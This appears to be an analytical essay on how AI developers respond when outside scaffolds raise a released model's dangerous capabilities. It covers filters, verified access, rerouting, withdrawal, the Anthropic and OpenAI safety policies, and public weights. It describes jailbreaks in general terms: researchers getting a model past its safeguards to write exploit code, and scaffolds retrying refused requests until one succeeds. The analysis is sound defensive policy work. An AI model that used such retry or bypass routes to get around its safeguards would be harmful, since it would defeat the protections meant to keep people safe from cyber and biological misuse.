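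A stricter filter acts sooner because it can block a request before the model answers, whatever software sent the request. But it also blocks more harmless requests. If a million requests a day include 100 from attackers, a filter that catches 95 percent of those and stops 1 percent of the harmless ones will block 95 dangerous requests and about 10,000 harmless ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that when the company released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it deliberately set its filters to block many requests that were probably benign, so that a jailbreak that got slightly past them would still reach nothing dangerous.

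Filters can also hinder reassessment. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* argues that Anthropic's safeguards made it impossible to measure the model's capabilities directly. When an outsider's scaffold fails on such a model, they can't easily tell whether the model lacks the ability or a filter intervened.

A scaffold can also retry a refused request. On OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent of requests and Astra refused 91.5 percent. If attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of five would get through is 1 − 0.59⁵, or about 93 percent, for Sol and 1 − 0.915⁵, or about 36 percent, for Astra. OpenAI has other safeguards besides refusals, but a developer needs monitoring that detects repeated failed attempts before one succeeds.

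Taking away tools works only if the developer provides them. Many outside scaffolds run commands on their builder's own computer and need only text from the developer. A lower token limit would restrict these scaffolds more, but it would restrict a programmer with a long job just as much, and an attacker could spread the work over several accounts.

The case for restricting fine-tuning is stronger. Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) that its safeguards might not pass their tests if untrusted users could fine-tune the model without moderation, because fine-tuning probably makes safeguards easy to remove. Restrictions disadvantage businesses that want to adapt the model to their own work.

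Verified access keeps a dangerous ability available only to people who can show a legitimate use for it. Anonymous attackers, whatever scaffold they use, must get past the filters or take over an approved account to reach the ability. Users who never need it lose little, but students and independent researchers may find it hard to qualify.

Developers already send some individual requests to weaker models. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes sending high-risk traffic for GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, to the older GPT-5.2. Anthropic sends requests that Fable 5's filters block to Claude Opus 4.8. The user still gets an answer, though perhaps a worse one. Against an outside scaffold, this helps only if the weaker model stays below the threshold in the same scaffold. A scaffold that raises one model's score from 35 to 62 percent might raise its predecessor's from 30 to 61 percent, so the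 developer has to test the replacement too.

Users also need to know when a company has limited a model. Futurism reported a fierce backlash after Anthropic made Fable 5 less effective on requests about developing frontier language models. Anthropic quickly adjusted the policy. OpenAI's request logs, by contrast, show which model answered.

Withdrawing a model stops every scaffold that uses the developer's servers, but it also stops every legitimate use. Anthropic had to withdraw two models in June 2026, though not because a capability level had risen. Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June, three days after the release of Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals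 from using either model. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic found that much weaker models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. If that finding is right, customers lost almost three weeks of access for very little gain in safety. A company that could already verify its customers might have been able to suspend only some of them.

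After the suspension, Anthropic began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scale rates a jailbreak by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it unlocks, how little effort an attack needs, and how easily others can obtain the technique. Companies could score scaffolds built by outsiders similarly. A free scaffold that turns novices into capable hackers would justify emergency measures. A scaffold that only experts can operate, and that barely beats public tools, might justify only closer monitoring.

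### What Anthropic promised, and what remains

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy set out what the company would do if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that Anthropic could not implement immediately. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve interim measures that were faster or simpler to put in place but gave "the same level of assurance" as the ASL-3 Standard. Anthropic might block some responses, switch to a weaker model for the dangerous subject or make its automated monitoring more sensitive to prevent misuse. It might also move the weights to an isolated network used for nothing else to protect them from theft. Among measures that were safe enough, it would choose the one that changed least for customers.

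If no interim measure was adequate, Anthropic would withdraw the model and offer one below the threshold until it could meet the ASL-3 Deployment Standard. If the weakness was in security, it would delete the weights, because withdrawing a model from sale would not stop a thief from copying it off the company's servers. Anthropic would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until ASL-3 security was in place. It expected to need these stronger restrictions only rarely.

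The best part of this sequence was the requirement of equal assurance, which meant Anthropic could not keep a model on sale under weaker protection just because withdrawing it would be expensive. But the two officers who decided the model's level also judged whether the interim measures were good enough, and the only deadline was "promptly". The sequence also began only once Anthropic had determined that the model needed ASL-3, whereas under the 2023 policy, sales to new customers would have stopped as soon as the ability was apparent.

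Version 3.4 contains none of these steps. Anthropic still plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections for models past the threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, so a model that crossed it after release should receive those protections. The policy no longer specifies what happens if the company can't provide them in time. If Anthropic departs from safeguards described in a Risk Report, it has to report the change, usually in the next Risk Report, and make "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase the risk.

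In its current policy, Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment in only two situations: when it has a clear lead in developing a model past its AI research threshold, and when every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures that Anthropic has yet to match. Neither would apply to an old model that a new scaffold had made more useful for biology. Anthropic says it "would strongly consider" a pause in other cases, which leaves withdrawal to its discretion.

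### OpenAI's cyber safeguards

OpenAI first treated a model as High for cybersecurity in February 2026. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* says the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached High but could not rule it out. OpenAI says it has strengthened its cyber safeguards with each launch since then.

| Model | Cyber level | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Below High | First safety training specific to cybersecurity |
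| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | High | Automated monitors, rerouting to GPT-5.2, identity checks for sensitive work |
| GPT-5.4 | High | More safeguards, then a permissive version for vetted defenders |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | High | Filters that use the model's internal activity, better coverage of universal jailbreaks |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Critical | Stronger refusal training, stricter limits for high-risk accounts, monitoring for unauthorised actions |

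Verified access developed alongside these protections. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that a request to find vulnerabilities in code may come from the code's owner or from someone planning to attack it. It is often impossible to tell which from the wording alone, so OpenAI began asking people who wanted to do high-risk security work to verify their identity.

In April OpenAI added further tiers. Vetted security firms and researchers in the highest tier could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refuses less and can analyse compiled software without its source code. Approved defenders using GPT-5.5 met fewer refusals, but OpenAI continued to block activity such as stealing credentials and deploying malware. Since June, individuals using the most permissive models have had to secure their accounts against phishing. This condition is sensible because a thief who took over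 an approved account could connect any scaffold to it.

OpenAI at first reserved Astra's advanced cyber abilities for a small group of testers and planned to give defenders wider access later. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, the company acknowledged that the restriction would also prevent some legitimate work on fixing vulnerabilities. By November, each approval covered only a specific person or service, a specific model and a specific product.

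Older models do not seem to receive all the new protections. Some protections are hard to transfer. Astra's refusal training changed only Astra's weights, and filters that use a model's internal activity probably need refitting for each model. OpenAI could extend its account monitoring more easily, but it applies the additional automated safeguards in its API to models rated High or Critical. Models rated below High apparently don't get these safeguards, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.2-Codex System Card* gave GPT-5.2-Codex such a rating.

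Even models at the same level have different protections. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) places Sol, Terra and the smaller Luna at High for cybersecurity, with safeguards adapted to each model. According to an OpenAI help page, requests to Sol and Terra may have to wait for an extra safety check, and users can retry them on Luna, which does not use that check. OpenAI announced its new monitoring for unauthorised actions only for "Astra-class models". None of these documents shows that GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, received the filters built for GPT-5.6.

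In April 2026, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* reported that sophisticated scaffolds were drawing stronger abilities from existing models by using more computing power, and concluded that safeguards "cannot wait for a single future threshold". Yet OpenAI's additional automated checks still depend on a threshold, so raising an older model to High would bring it under those checks.

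### Whether any developer has done it

Web searches found no case of a developer raising a released model's level because of better elicitation alone. OpenAI's announcements about its cyber levels, the changelog of Astra's system card and the changelog in Anthropic's policy do not record one either. The searches did not cover Anthropic's Risk Reports or documents from Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, which may contain a case.

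In the public cases, the higher level came with a new model. Anthropic first applied ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4, after deciding that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need them. OpenAI also raised the level for new models, GPT-5.3-Codex and Astra.

The only reported change to a released model's rating was a downgrade. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal story, reports that OpenAI flagged GPT-5 internally as high-risk for biology in summer 2025 and downgraded it that autumn, although employees kept finding problematic answers. The downgrade is hard to interpret because OpenAI's later system cards describe newer models as High for biology, with the safeguards it uses "for other models in the GPT‑5 family". The Journal may have been describing an internal rating separate from the published level.

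The lack of cases does not show that released models never cross a threshold. Many were already at High as a precaution, so a modest gain would not have changed their level. Companies also retire old models, which removes the need to reclassify them. In August 2026, for instance, OpenAI replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT with newer models. But companies also may not have retested their older models with the latest scaffolds, and outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right.

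### Public weights

Almost none of these responses work once a model's weights are public. The developer can't check users' identity or send their requests to a weaker model, and users can remove any filter that came with the download. Withdrawing the model may make it harder for new users to get, but people who already have copies can keep using and sharing them, even if the developer deletes its own.

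To meet the ASL-3 Deployment Standard in version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic had to show that realistic attackers were highly unlikely to consistently get dangerous help from the model. It noted that this might be "difficult or impossible" if the weights were public. A model that needs ASL-3 safeguards is therefore probably unsuitable for release with public weights, and a developer can't publish the weights first and add the safeguards later.

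The standard before publication should therefore depend on what an attacker could do with the model without any safeguards, plus a buffer for later gains, so even a refusal rate like Astra's would matter little.

A developer could estimate that buffer better by hosting a model for six months or a year before publishing its weights. Outsiders would build scaffolds for it, and the developer would see how quickly its scores rose while it could still respond. In the earlier example, the model that reached 62 percent in month 4 would still be on the developer's servers, and the developer could decide never to publish it. The trial would miss some gains from unrestricted fine-tuning, so testers would have to measure those themselves.

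Other companies may release equally capable models in the meantime. In February 2026, OpenAI expected models with strong cyber abilities to become widely available soon, including some with public weights, and gave this as a reason to get its own models to defenders first. If that is right, restrictions on a hosted model mainly delay attackers, and their value depends on how many vulnerabilities defenders fix before attackers can find them with a public-weight model, which nobody can withdraw.
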